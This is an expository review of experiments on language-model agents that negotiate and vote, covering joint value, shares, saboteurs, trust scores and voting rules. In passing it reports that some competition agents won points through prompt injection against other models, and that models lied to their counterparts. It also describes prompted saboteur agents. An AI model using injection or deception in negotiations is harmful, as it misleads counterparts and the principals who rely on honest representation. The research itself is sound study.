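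In a second experiment, requiring agents to ask for something in return made single offers look more sensible but did not improve the deals. Before every offer, both agents had to fill in a template with a term to concede, a term to demand and the resulting exchange. When both agents had lists, the average distance between their deals and the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto optimal deals, was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. In one transcript, each agent proposed a reasonable exchange, but the two proposals interfered with each other.

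The failure rate also rose, from 13% to 20%, which the researchers count against the template. This rise could easily be noise, because two sets of 100 trials run under the same conditions, with neither lists nor a template, had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

In the same experiment, deals were closer to the frontier when both sides had lists, at an average distance of 0.053, compared with 0.084 without lists or a template. So the agents used what they knew to find better deals, but the side that knew more did not get a larger share.

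### How the best models compare with trained people

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, measured joint value and shares separately, using scenarios adapted from negotiation courses for MBA students. They subtract each side's fallback, b, from its score, u, and call the sum of what is left the total pie:

P = (u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂).

In the example with the books and the hat, each agent gets 0 if they reach no deal, and the most they can gain together is 16. A 10–6 deal achieves that maximum and gives the first agent 62.5% of it.

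The researchers measured joint value in a negotiation over a job offer with several issues. At the end of their course, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4% of the maximum joint value. Each AI model negotiated against a copy of itself, with and without a planning aid. The aid kept a running record of the negotiation, including what the other side seemed to want, and set goals and tactics for each round.

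| Negotiators | Share of the largest pie | With the planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Pairs of students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The aid added about ten percentage points for the models that began below the students and almost nothing for GPT-5. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in negotiations over several issues, its accuracy in calculating scores fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because it had more text to keep track of. An agent needs to calculate a package's score correctly to tell reliably whether the package meets its threshold. Without the aid, though, every model respected its fallback at least 95% of the time.

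These results make language models in general look better at bargaining than they are, because Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and removed those that failed basic tests, such as whether they walked away when no acceptable deal existed. Two copies of one model may also understand each other more easily than two students do. Because the same model played both sides, the results don't show whether it can protect one principal against a different negotiator.

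Students therefore also negotiated against GPT-5. When they bargained over the price of a property, with nothing to trade, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the value at stake on average. This was its only clear win over people. In a hiring negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 had the planning aid but took 46.2%, while the students took 53.8%. That analysis covered only 40 negotiations, so the difference could be chance. The students had also just been coached on this type of problem.

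A principal may also care how its agent wins its share. In contests between different models, those that lied more than their opponents won a slightly larger share. GPT-5.2 had a lie rate of 33.9%, according to the language model that judged the transcripts. A legislator who must bargain with the same colleagues next month might not want a larger share won by lying.

### When a friendly agent does better

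Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied bargaining style through a competition that invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Another model rated from 0 to 100 how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side).

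In the tenancy and job negotiations, warm agents earned more points than cold ones and created more joint value, mainly because they reached agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and warmth had no clear effect on joint value. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal.

Whether a principal should want a warm agent therefore depends on the fallback. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and gets 50 points from each, while a cold agent reaches one 60% of the time and gets 60. If failure is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 45 points and the cold one 36. If the principal has a fallback worth 40, the averages become

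0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 and 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52,

and the cold agent is better. (These numbers are invented.) A party that can govern comfortably without a partner is in the second position, and one that faces an election it expects to lose is in the first.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The competition therefore shows that warmth was correlated with success, but not that it caused it. Some agents also did well by using prompt injection, planting text in a message to make the other model follow new instructions, and points won that way are not evidence of skill at finding trades.

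### Similar totals from different behaviour

A friendly agent can also give too much away. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Over nine turns, the players took turns proposing a trade to the other two. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, who kept their gains as real money, and then repeated the same starting positions with language models.

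Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20 each, another values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the first player sells five blue chips to the second, their combined gain is 5 × $0.70 = $3.50. The number of green chips the buyer pays determines only how they split that gain. At two green chips, the seller gains nothing and the buyer gains the full $3.50. At five, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer $2.00, and at eight, the seller gains $3.00 and the buyer $0.50.

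With three colours of chip, groups of people captured 59% of the largest possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, and others often refused. GPT-4o offered many chips for few, sometimes at a loss, and other copies usually accepted. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, made similarly generous offers but captured only 42–45% of the possible gain across the versions of the game. Both models date from 2024.

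A generous player loses little in a group where everyone is generous, because each player receives about as many good offers as it makes. An opponent that accepted such offers but never made them would gain at a generous agent's expense. Qian and colleagues could not observe this, because people played only with people and each kind of agent played only with its own kind.

The researchers also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that estimates the other players' values and revises those estimates after each acceptance or refusal. It always proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that someone would accept. The other players often refused, yet groups of these programs achieved 74–80% of the possible gain, more than people or language models did.

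The Bayesian agents proposed only trades that would profit them and accepted any that did, so every completed trade increased the total. A language model that proposes a trade at a loss to itself can reduce the total. Unlike many people, the Bayesian agents also never rejected a profitable offer because it was greedy. Their success shows that an agent can pursue its own gain without reducing the total, at least when its opponents judge each offer only by its worth.

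### How the findings fit together

Much of the conflict between these findings disappears once the joint value of a deal is separated from each side's share. Even in the car sale, the most negative of these studies, the informed agents ended close to the Pareto frontier, and GPT-5 created nearly all of the possible joint value when it bargained with a copy of itself. But the car-sale agents could not turn their knowledge into an advantage for their own side, and there is little evidence elsewhere that agents can do so when several issues are open. GPT-5 roughly tied with coached students. The trained Qwen agent did improve its own score, but against one fixed opponent whose habits it had four rounds to learn.

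Weak models explain some of the rest. Qwen-2.5-7B could not write down a deal it had already found, and the competition used GPT-4o-mini, also a weak model, partly to save money. But a more capable model is not always a better negotiator, since Claude Opus 4.5 created less joint value than the students until it had the planning aid.

The planning aid improved results, while the similar trade template did not. The template prompted agents for one exchange at a time, whereas the aid carried a record and a plan from round to round. This fits the diagnosis of Cosentino and colleagues, who think that agents can state a trade but cannot coordinate concessions over several turns. It does not prove the diagnosis, because the two tools were never tried on the same task, and agents with both lists were already so near the frontier that the template could add little. A direct test would be to give the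 planning aid to the sellers in the car sale. If the diagnosis is right, they should begin to get something back for their concessions.

Efficient bargaining between two sides can still be bad politics. In the council example, the vote trade between A and B would achieve 100% of the joint gains available to them, however much it harmed C.

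## Package deals among five or six parties

A person whom a trade would harm is better protected with a seat at the table and a vote. But every extra party brings another threshold, so fewer packages can satisfy everyone. Researchers study this problem with scoreable games, a format that Lawrence Susskind described in 1985 as a way to teach negotiation. Each party has a private sheet that gives it points for every option on every issue. With five issues, its score for a package x is

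u(x) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + s₃(x₃) + s₄(x₄) + s₅(x₅),

where x₁ is the package's option on the first issue and s₁(x₁) is the number of points the party gets for that option. The party should accept only if u(x) reaches its threshold.

The sheet below comes from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026). It belongs to SkyDrop Logistics, a fictional company that wants permits for small freight depots on Chicago streets.

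| Issue | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community access | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Workforce | 26 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Where the depots open | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Noise and environment | 3 | 0 | 44 | 27 |
| Fees and risk | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

SkyDrop's ideal package scores 100, and its threshold is 62. If it takes its second choice on noise and environment, it scores 83. If it also takes its second choice on the workforce, it scores 68, still acceptable. But with option 1 on noise and environment, SkyDrop scores only 59 even with its favourite option on every other issue. Its agent should refuse every package that includes that option, although nobody has told it that this issue is a red line.

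### A game that one agent could play alone

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted one of the teaching games for language models. In the main version, a company wants to build a sports complex. A second party provides money and can veto the project, and the other four include an environmental league and a group of rival cities. The five issues have three to five options each, which makes 720 possible packages. A package succeeds if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the company and the funder. The agents talk for 24 turns, and then the company's agent makes a final offer.

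With the best prompt, groups of GPT-4 agents agreed a successful package in 81% of games, and one that satisfied all six parties in 33%. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 20%. GPT-4's success rate was only 15% when the prompt also required agents to score earlier offers and draft three packages before choosing one. Abdelnabi and colleagues noticed that these agents tended to choose packages that scored well for themselves, and the company's offers stopped moving towards the other parties.

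A weak agent could also hurt every party, including its own principal. When GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played the other parties, the success rate fell to 50%, and every party did worse than in an all-GPT-4 group.

The researchers then changed the instructions of one or two agents. They told a greedy agent to maximise its own score while still seeking a deal. A saboteur scored more if the talks failed, and they suggested that it isolate one party by promoting packages that this party would oppose but others might support.

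| Instructions to the agents | Games with a successful package |
|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| One party that wants to restrict the project is greedy | 57% |
| The company is greedy | 27% |
| A saboteur chooses its own victim | 63% |
| A saboteur has an assigned victim | 58% |

A saboteur with an assigned victim lowered the victim's score in the final package. It was most effective when its preferences resembled those of the company and the funder, because the three then formed a powerful coalition. A saboteur that chose its own victim often made proposals so plainly against the majority that the other agents ignored it.

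The saboteur's effect on the success rate is harder to judge. In the ordinary game, a package could leave out any one party except the company and the funder, but with a saboteur present it had to satisfy all five of the others. Some of the fall from 81% may come from this stricter definition of success.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) reran the game with newer models in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* and found a more basic problem, that one agent could succeed about as often without negotiating. They gave the company's agent the rules and its own score sheet, and asked it for a final package without hearing from the other parties. Running on GPT-4o Mini, the lone agent succeeded in 9 games out of 10, compared with 8 out of 10 for a full group of six.

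The lone agent could do this because the game's description reveals most of what the other parties want, including the environmental league's fear for dolphins and sea lions and the other cities' demand for compensation. An agent that reads this can offer the cities $300 million, halfway between nothing and $600 million, without asking them. The original study already contained a hint of this problem, since its GPT-4 agents correctly guessed 61% of the other parties' preferences before anyone had spoken.

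The result depends on the prompt. With a different one, the lone GPT-4o Mini agent succeeded in 3 of 10 games and the group in 7. Each figure comes from only ten games, so neither comparison is precise. Still, a high score in this game is poor evidence that agents can learn what others want by talking to them.

García and colleagues also point out that the other five agents never vote. Code compares each party's score for the final offer with its threshold and records a yes or no. An agent therefore cannot accept a final offer that hurts its principal or reject one that helps, both of which would be serious mistakes for a representative.

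There is little room to improve a package once it passes, either. After correcting an error in the original code, García and colleagues counted 77 acceptable packages instead of 55, and 62 of them were Pareto optimal. The agents mostly have to find any acceptable package, and logrolling beyond that point earns them little as a group. (The project negotiation on which Jiang and colleagues trained their agent was a two-party adaptation of this game.)

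### A game with real votes

García and colleagues recommended that future games let the agents vote for themselves. TASMAN, a game Sarker and colleagues published in October 2026, does this. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible packages. In each round, one agent proposes a package and gives a short public reason, then the other four vote at the same time. A package passes if four of the five parties accept it, counting the proposer, and the first package to pass ends the game. If nothing passes in 15 rounds, each party gets its fallback.

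One of the five parties is a hidden saboteur. In the Chicago example it is the aviation safety board, which has a plausible list of public preferences. Its real threshold for accepting a package is above 100, the highest possible score, so it prefers failure to any package. According to its prompt, voting no on a package that will fail anyway achieves nothing, and voting with the majority in such cases makes it look cooperative.

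The other four parties are honest, and in every game at least seven packages meet all four of their thresholds. They can pass any of these without the saboteur, but they have to search for them, because such packages make up less than 1% of the total.

The honest agents are either general agents or hard bargainers. General agents are prompted to treat any package that meets their threshold and preserves one or two of their top priorities as a good outcome. Hard bargainers are prompted to reject, by default, a package that only just meets their threshold, and to settle only when they have strong evidence that the other parties will concede no more. The main set of games has two agents of each type, and a second set has one hard bargainer and three general agents.

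The option labels are vague, such as "Milestone-based commitments released in stages", so an agent can't guess much from a party's name, but each agent's prompt describes what the others probably care about. Sarker and colleagues did not test whether one agent could write a passable package alone.

### Agreements that hurt the people represented

The table shows the main set of games, before the researchers added any information about trust. The same model played all five parties. A model with reasoning switched on writes out its working at length before it answers.

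| Model | Games with an agreement | Invalid agreements | Games with a valid agreement | Average gain over fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini (OpenAI), no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% | 16.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek), reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% | 17.5 points |
| Grok-4.1-Fast (xAI), no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% | 7.2 points |
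| Gemini-2.5-Flash (Google), reasoning | 47.0% | 0% | 47.0% | 8.6 points |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% | 7.8 points |

An agreement is invalid if an agent accepted it even though it fell below that agent's own threshold. The invalid rates are shares of agreements, not of all games. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning agreed in 199 of 200 games, and its invalid rate of 67.8% matches 135 of 199 agreements but no whole number of games out of 200. With reasoning, it made 191 agreements, and its rate of 14.7% matches 28 of them. The fourth column gives valid agreements as a share of all games, which without reasoning is 64 of 200, or 32%.

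GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning has the highest agreement rate in the table but the fewest valid agreements, and its principals gained least. In about two-thirds of its games, at least one agent accepted a deal that left its principal worse off than walking away. For example, if SkyDrop's agent accepts a package worth 59, the game counts as an agreement, but SkyDrop ends up 3 points worse off than with no deal. A party can also end up below its threshold after voting no, if the other four outvote it. That does not make the agreement invalid, because the party's agent did nothing wrong.

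The last column shows the average gain for the four honest parties, counting a failed game as zero. It is positive for every model because the winners' gains outweigh the losses. Gemini failed to reach agreement in more than half of its games, yet its principals gained almost twice as much on average as those of GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning.

Agents can also have a high agreement rate but lose value by accepting good deals too late. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied two-party bargaining in supply chains and found that agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. After a deduction for delay, they realised only 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for a benchmark of rational bargainers.

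The published rates do not show why the TASMAN agents accepted bad packages. The agents may have added up their points wrongly, or calculated correctly and accepted anyway to avoid deadlock. The voting prompt includes an instruction for each agent to consider its total score in its private notes, so those notes might show which happened. Turning on reasoning sharply cut the invalid rate for both models tested with and without it, which is compatible with either explanation.

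The screened models in the two-party tests by Zhu and colleagues rarely accepted deals worth less than their fallbacks. All the models in TASMAN are small or fast versions, so larger models may make fewer of these mistakes. A rule in code that blocks yes votes on deals below the threshold would prevent them.

### Offers that agents should have taken

Such a rule would not have helped Gemini or Grok with reasoning on, because neither made any invalid agreements. Their groups failed because agents rejected acceptable offers. In the main set, Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the offers that met their thresholds, and Grok's rejected 81%. Across both sets of games and all the later trust experiments, the two models' rejection rates for such offers ranged from roughly 60% to 82%.

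These rates cover only the hard bargainers, whose prompts told them to be difficult. Rejecting an acceptable offer can also be sensible if a better one is likely to follow. One agent turned down a package worth 77 points because it still hoped for one worth 92. If its fallback was 62, like SkyDrop's, waiting pays only when

92p + 62(1 − p) > 77,

where p is the chance of eventually getting the better package. That requires p to be above one half. In the main set of games, Gemini and Grok reached any agreement at all only about half the time, so such a gamble would usually have been a bad one.

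DeepSeek's results suggest that the problem was failing to stop bargaining. Its hard bargainers had the same instructions and rejected 58% of acceptable offers, but its groups still agreed in 94.5% of games, after an average of seven rounds. Gemini and Grok took more than twelve rounds when they did agree.

The extra rounds did not produce better packages for the group. Dividing each model's average gain by its agreement rate gives about 18 points per agreement for Gemini, 19 for Grok and 18.5 for DeepSeek. These are averages over all four honest parties, so a hard bargainer may still have won a larger share by waiting, but its principal gained nothing extra in the many games that ended without a deal.

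A principal who tells an agent to be tough probably wants it to push for better terms and then take the best available. The hard bargainer's prompt stated that a bearable deal is better than no deal once the other parties will concede nothing more, but Gemini and Grok agents seldom concluded that this point had come.

### Finding the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues tested whether agents learn whom to trust over repeated negotiations, as people do, by having the same five parties play twenty different games in a row. After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1, starting from 0.5. Only these scores carried over to the next game, not the transcripts.

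The researchers compared three ways of calculating the scores. In one, the agent chose its own criteria. In another, it filled in a fixed rubric, which included how often a party's rejection had been decisive. The third was an older formula called the beta reputation system. The agent counted positive acts, such as accepting an offer that met its stated conditions, and negative ones, such as breaking a commitment. Code then calculated

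trust = (P + 1) ÷ (P + N + 2),

where P and N are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. Each game with any evidence adds one unit, split between P and N in proportion to the acts, and earlier evidence shrinks by 10% after every game. A party that behaves badly throughout its first game falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and after a second such game to 0.26.

All three methods identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game in the main set, honest Gemini and Grok agents scored it lowest of their four counterparts in 82.5–100% of assessments, compared with the 25% expected from random ranking. A Grok saboteur was harder to detect than a Gemini one.

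Yet no group of Gemini or Grok agents agreed significantly more often when it merely received its trust scores. This is partly because two rejections defeat a package and the saboteur usually casts one, so any single honest agent can then block the deal. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main set, at least one package that all four honest parties should have accepted failed because a single hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. For Grok, the share was up to 48%.

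The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents concluded that their vote would make no difference. One wrote in its private notes that City and Safety would both reject the package again, so it would fail regardless. City then accepted, and the package failed because this agent had voted no. The Stanford agents that gave something up for votes they already had may have made a related mistake.

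### What explicit guidance added

The researchers next told agents how to use the scores. If highly trusted parties back a package that an agent can accept, the agent should assume it is probably close to the best available. If one party will never vote yes, the proposer should stop trying to win it over and satisfy everyone else. To check whether the scores themselves mattered, the researchers also tested this guidance with every score fixed at 0.5 and with scores drawn at random before each game.

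The table gives agreement rates. The agents' own scores here are those based on criteria they chose themselves.

| What the agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Own scores, no guidance | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Guidance, all scores 0.5 | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 49.0% |
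| Guidance, random scores | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| Guidance, own scores | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |

The largest improvement over having no scores was 23 points, to 68.5%, for Grok in the set with one hard bargainer. The beta reputation system gave the same result. Gemini gained 16 points in that set and nothing in the main one, although it had been better than Grok at identifying the saboteur when each model chose its own criteria.

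Guidance with fixed scores lowered agreement in three of the four columns, so the instructions alone cannot explain the gains. Random scores are a tougher comparison, because Grok's agreement rate in the last column still rose by 10 points with them. That rise could be chance, but the fairest estimate of what informative scores added there is the remaining 13 points, which are unlikely to be due to chance.

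In a further test, Grok agents with guidance received the scores that agents without guidance had formed earlier. With one hard bargainer, their agreement rate was 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than that of the agents who had formed the scores, depending on the scoring method. The scores had therefore contained useful information that the first agents did not use. (The gain of 30.5 points starts from a group that agreed in only 35.5% of games, fewer than the groups with no scores at all.)

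The guidance changed how Grok agents voted and what they proposed. Their hard bargainers more often argued that the saboteur would keep blocking and that they should settle with the others. Proposers more often wrote packages that could pass without the saboteur's vote. By contrast, Gemini agents had ignored or overridden their trust scores in 74–94% of the cases where they cast the vote that sank a deal. One reasoned, correctly, that its high trust in a proposer did not oblige it to accept the proposal, but the deal it was rejecting was good for its principal.

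A package can pass with one rejection, and agents read in the guidance that a party that never votes yes may already account for that rejection. This nearly gives away the solution, because every game had exactly one such party. Sarker and colleagues did not report games without a saboteur, where the same advice could lead agents to give up on an honest party too early.

### Saboteurs and honest opponents

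In politics, a party that votes against every package may be sincere. Suppose residents near the Chicago depots want no depots at all. They prefer their fallback to any of the 1,024 packages, so a faithful agent should reject every package. It would have the same threshold as the saboteur and differ only in saying so openly. The other parties may be entitled to form a majority without it, but they would be wrong to treat it as dishonest.

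The trust scores did not always distinguish firm bargaining from bad faith. With the fixed rubric, Gemini agents ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. Of the proposals they voted on from parties they distrusted, only 27–30% came from the saboteur, and most of the rest came from honest hard bargainers. The hard bargainers lost trust for following their instructions to press for their principals' priorities.

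Some agents made the opposite mistake. When Grok agents had guidance and chose their own criteria, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, while general agents gave it 0.31. In their private notes, the hard bargainers often treated steady rejection as a sign of reliability. The saboteur's vote was indeed easy to predict, but that was no reason to believe it was negotiating in good faith.

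## Which compromises reach the vote

A party that votes against a package may earlier have asked for one that every party could accept. The roll call doesn't record that request, and the agenda setter decides whether the requested package reaches a vote.

### What control of the ballot is worth

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) gave the standard account of how much that control is worth. In its model, legislators divide a fixed sum, set to 1. One legislator, chosen at random, proposes a division, and all of them vote on it. If it fails, they repeat the process with a new random draw until a proposal passes.

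Suppose three legislators are dividing a sum and lose nothing by waiting. If a proposal fails, they will still divide the whole sum later, and each has the same chance of every role in the next round, so each can expect 1/3. A legislator should therefore vote for any proposal that gives her at least 1/3. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, so she gives 1/3 to one colleague, nothing to the other, and keeps 2/3. Under unanimity, she needs both votes, so everyone gets 1/3.

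This behaviour is consistent with the expected share of 1/3. Before the draw under majority rule, a legislator has one chance in three of proposing and getting 2/3, one in three of being the paid partner and getting 1/3, and one in three of getting nothing, which averages to 1/3.

This solution assumes that legislators ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, patient legislators could settle on any division, as Baranski and Morton (2020) point out in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*.

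The sum usually shrinks after each failed round. If a fraction δ survives, the proposer must offer δ/3 of the sum to each voter whose support she needs, so she keeps 1 − δ/3 under majority rule and 1 − 2δ/3 under unanimity. When δ is 0, the proposal is a final offer, and she can keep everything under either rule. If the voters have fallbacks, she must match the fallback of each voter she needs. A final offer is much easier to get right, because she only has to check what each voter would get if the vote failed and doesn't have to predict later rounds.

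### A proposer that defeated itself

Ali (2026) gave language models this easier task in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Each of three agents represented a group and was told to get the best payoff for it. One agent publicly requested one of four plans, a second chose the only plan to be offered, and all three voted on it. If any agent voted no, every group got its fallback. The payoffs in one game were as follows.

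| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 | 169 |
| Lopsided plan | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 | 181 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 125 |
| Proposer's compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 154 |

The proposer offered the lopsided plan. The requesting party would have lost 9 points under it and voted no, so everyone got the fallback. Under majority rule, this offer would have been the proposer's best choice, since two votes would have passed it. But the vote had to be unanimous, and the proposer's own group got 41 points instead of the 57 it could have had.

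The offer could still be a reasonable gamble if the requesting party might vote for a loss. If q is the chance of that, the lopsided plan beats the proposer's compromise when

77q + 41(1 − q) > 57,

which requires q to be above 4/9. But the requesting party had just asked for 58 points and had a fallback of 42, so the proposer had no good reason to think it would accept 33 nearly half the time.

Ali ran 60 such games with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B playing all three roles. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. Each copy made an offer, and three agents voted on it without seeing the counts.

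| Plan the proposer offered | Without counts | With counts | Result of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided plan | 54 | 29 | All vetoed |
| Requested compromise | 4 | 17 | All passed |
| Proposer's compromise | 2 | 14 | All passed |

The counts raised the number of mutual gains passed from 6 to 31, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games only the copy with counts got a mutual gain passed, and in one game only the copy without them did.

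An earlier set of 60 games showed a larger rise, from 1 to 37. But in those games, only the proposer with the counts got an extra reminder about the three votes, so the reminder might have caused some of the improvement. The later experiment removed that doubt by giving both copies the reminder.

Agreements were lost because of the offers the proposer chose, not because of voting mistakes. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the harmed party vetoed all 83 that would have lowered its score. In all 60 games, that party had also asked for an offer that helped everyone.

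The perfect voting is less impressive than it looks, because Ali had screened the models for it. To qualify, a model had to get at least 23 of 24 test decisions right and reject every offer that would hurt its group when its vote was pivotal. A smaller Qwen model got 22 right and did not qualify. The voters also saw their payoff from the offer next to their fallback payoff, so they only had to compare two numbers. In the five-party game, the agents that accepted packages below their thresholds had to add up five scores first.

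### Did the proposer learn to count votes?

Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer picking at random would offer one of them half the time. With the counts, Qwen offered one in 31 of 60 games, about the same as chance. Without the counts, it did so in only 6 of 60, because it kept choosing the plan with the highest number for its own group.

In the game in the table, a proposer would get 41 points by always offering the lopsided plan, an average of 47.5 by choosing among the four plans at random, and 51 by putting the other party's request to the vote. Ali did not hold votes on random offers or offers copied from the request. But every request was a mutual gain and the voters approved every mutual gain they saw, so putting the request to the vote would probably have produced an agreement in nearly all 60 games.

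As Ali acknowledges, the proposer may also have followed a crude rule, such as choosing any plan marked with a three. Its choices between the two compromises are consistent with this. If Qwen had worked out which plans would pass and then favored its own group, it would always have chosen the compromise that gave it more. It chose that one 14 times and the requested one 17 times, roughly what random choice would produce, though it may instead have been deferring to the request. In 29 games, it offered a plan marked with a two, although its instructions called for three votes.

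Showing the same counts under majority rule would help separate the explanations. Two votes would then be enough, so a proposer that understood the numbers should keep offering the lopsided plan. If it switched to a plan marked with a three, it would be following the cue, or perhaps showing concern for the third group that went beyond its instructions.

The counts also depend on knowing every group's payoffs, which in politics the groups would have to report themselves. A group that wanted its favourite plan could claim to lose from all the others. Qian and colleagues cite a theoretical result that when bargainers have private information, no procedure can both guarantee an efficient outcome and give everyone a reason to be truthful.

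Fallbacks can be uncertain too. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) models its negotiations on an American practice in which an agency invites affected parties to negotiate a rule before it adopts one. If the agents leave an issue unresolved after 15 turns, an authority decides it. A proposer in that position has to guess what the authority would do before it can count the groups that gain from a plan.

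### Majority and unanimity

Ali also compared the two voting rules, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in games with eight plans. In the 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, only one plan helped everyone. The agenda setter made an opening offer, the other two agents replied with counteroffers, and the agenda setter then made a final offer. Each of these games had two endings under each rule, giving 24 final votes per rule. In one ending, the agents saw only which plans the others had named, and in the other they also saw the accompanying messages.

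Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each cost one group points. Under unanimity, 2 passed, and both were mutual gains. In six other games, one plan was best for everybody, and the agents passed it every time under both rules.

Under unanimity, agents other than the agenda setter also contributed to the failure. None of the 24 counteroffers named the compromise that helped everyone, whereas Qwen's requesting party named a mutual gain in every game. The GPT-4.1 agenda setters chose that compromise in 2 of 24 final offers, compared with an average of 3 if they had picked at random among eight plans. Reading the others' messages had no clear effect on how much the agenda setter conceded.

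A fuller aid worked better, though nobody voted on the resulting offers. Ali gave GPT-4.1 the recorded conversations and asked it for new final offers. Some prompts also included the number of groups that would gain from each plan, the number of votes required and an instruction to assume that agents vote for gains and against losses. Across the 12 conflict games under unanimity, GPT-4.1 offered the compromise once with the standard prompt and nine times with the aid. A random choice would have produced it once or twice. However, a proposer using the aid could also have found the compromise by simply looking for the plan listed as benefiting three groups.

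Across all 18 games, the worst-off group's payoff was about 5 points higher under unanimity, on a scale from 0 to 100. But 22 of the 24 conflict votes under that rule left everybody with the fallback.

Unanimity can leave the groups with much less in total. In the four-plan game above, majority rule would pass the lopsided plan, which has the largest sum, 181. If the proposer makes the same offer under unanimity, the requesting party vetoes it and the groups end up with 125 between them. The requesting party is 9 points better off than under the lopsided plan, but the other two groups lose 65. Guttman raised this objection to unanimity in 1998. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reply that a project with a larger total benefit must have some version that compensates the losers and could win everyone's vote. Here the proposer could give 10 of its 77 points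 to the requesting party, leaving the three groups with 67, 43 and 71, all above their fallbacks. Ali's agents could not do this because they had to choose from a fixed list. The enforceable promises that Lazrak and Zhang studied would allow it.

Buchanan and Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* that when a decision needs more votes, a group can impose a loss on someone less often, but its members spend more time and effort reaching agreement. They expected this time and effort to rise partly because a person with a veto has a reason to hold out for more.

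### How people use the same powers

Miller and Vanberg tested that prediction on 48 Oxford students, who divided £20 in groups of three. The money shrank by 10% after every failed round, so the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts a percentage split of about 70–30–0 under majority rule and 40–30–30 under unanimity.

Under majority rule, about half of the first proposals were equal three-way splits. The students learned with experience to leave somebody out, and in the last ten of the fifteen games 78% of proposals gave one person nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each person at least 30%. The students therefore adapted their offers to the voting rule, which Qwen mostly failed to do without help. However, the students had a somewhat easier task, since an equal split is an obvious offer when everyone is in the same position, and Ali's menus had no such obvious choice.

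The students passed 87% of first-round proposals under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual students also rejected more offers under unanimity. When an offer was worth about what a voter should accept according to the model, they rejected it 48% of the time under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg explain that someone who refuses under majority rule may get nothing in the next round, while someone with a veto cannot be left out.

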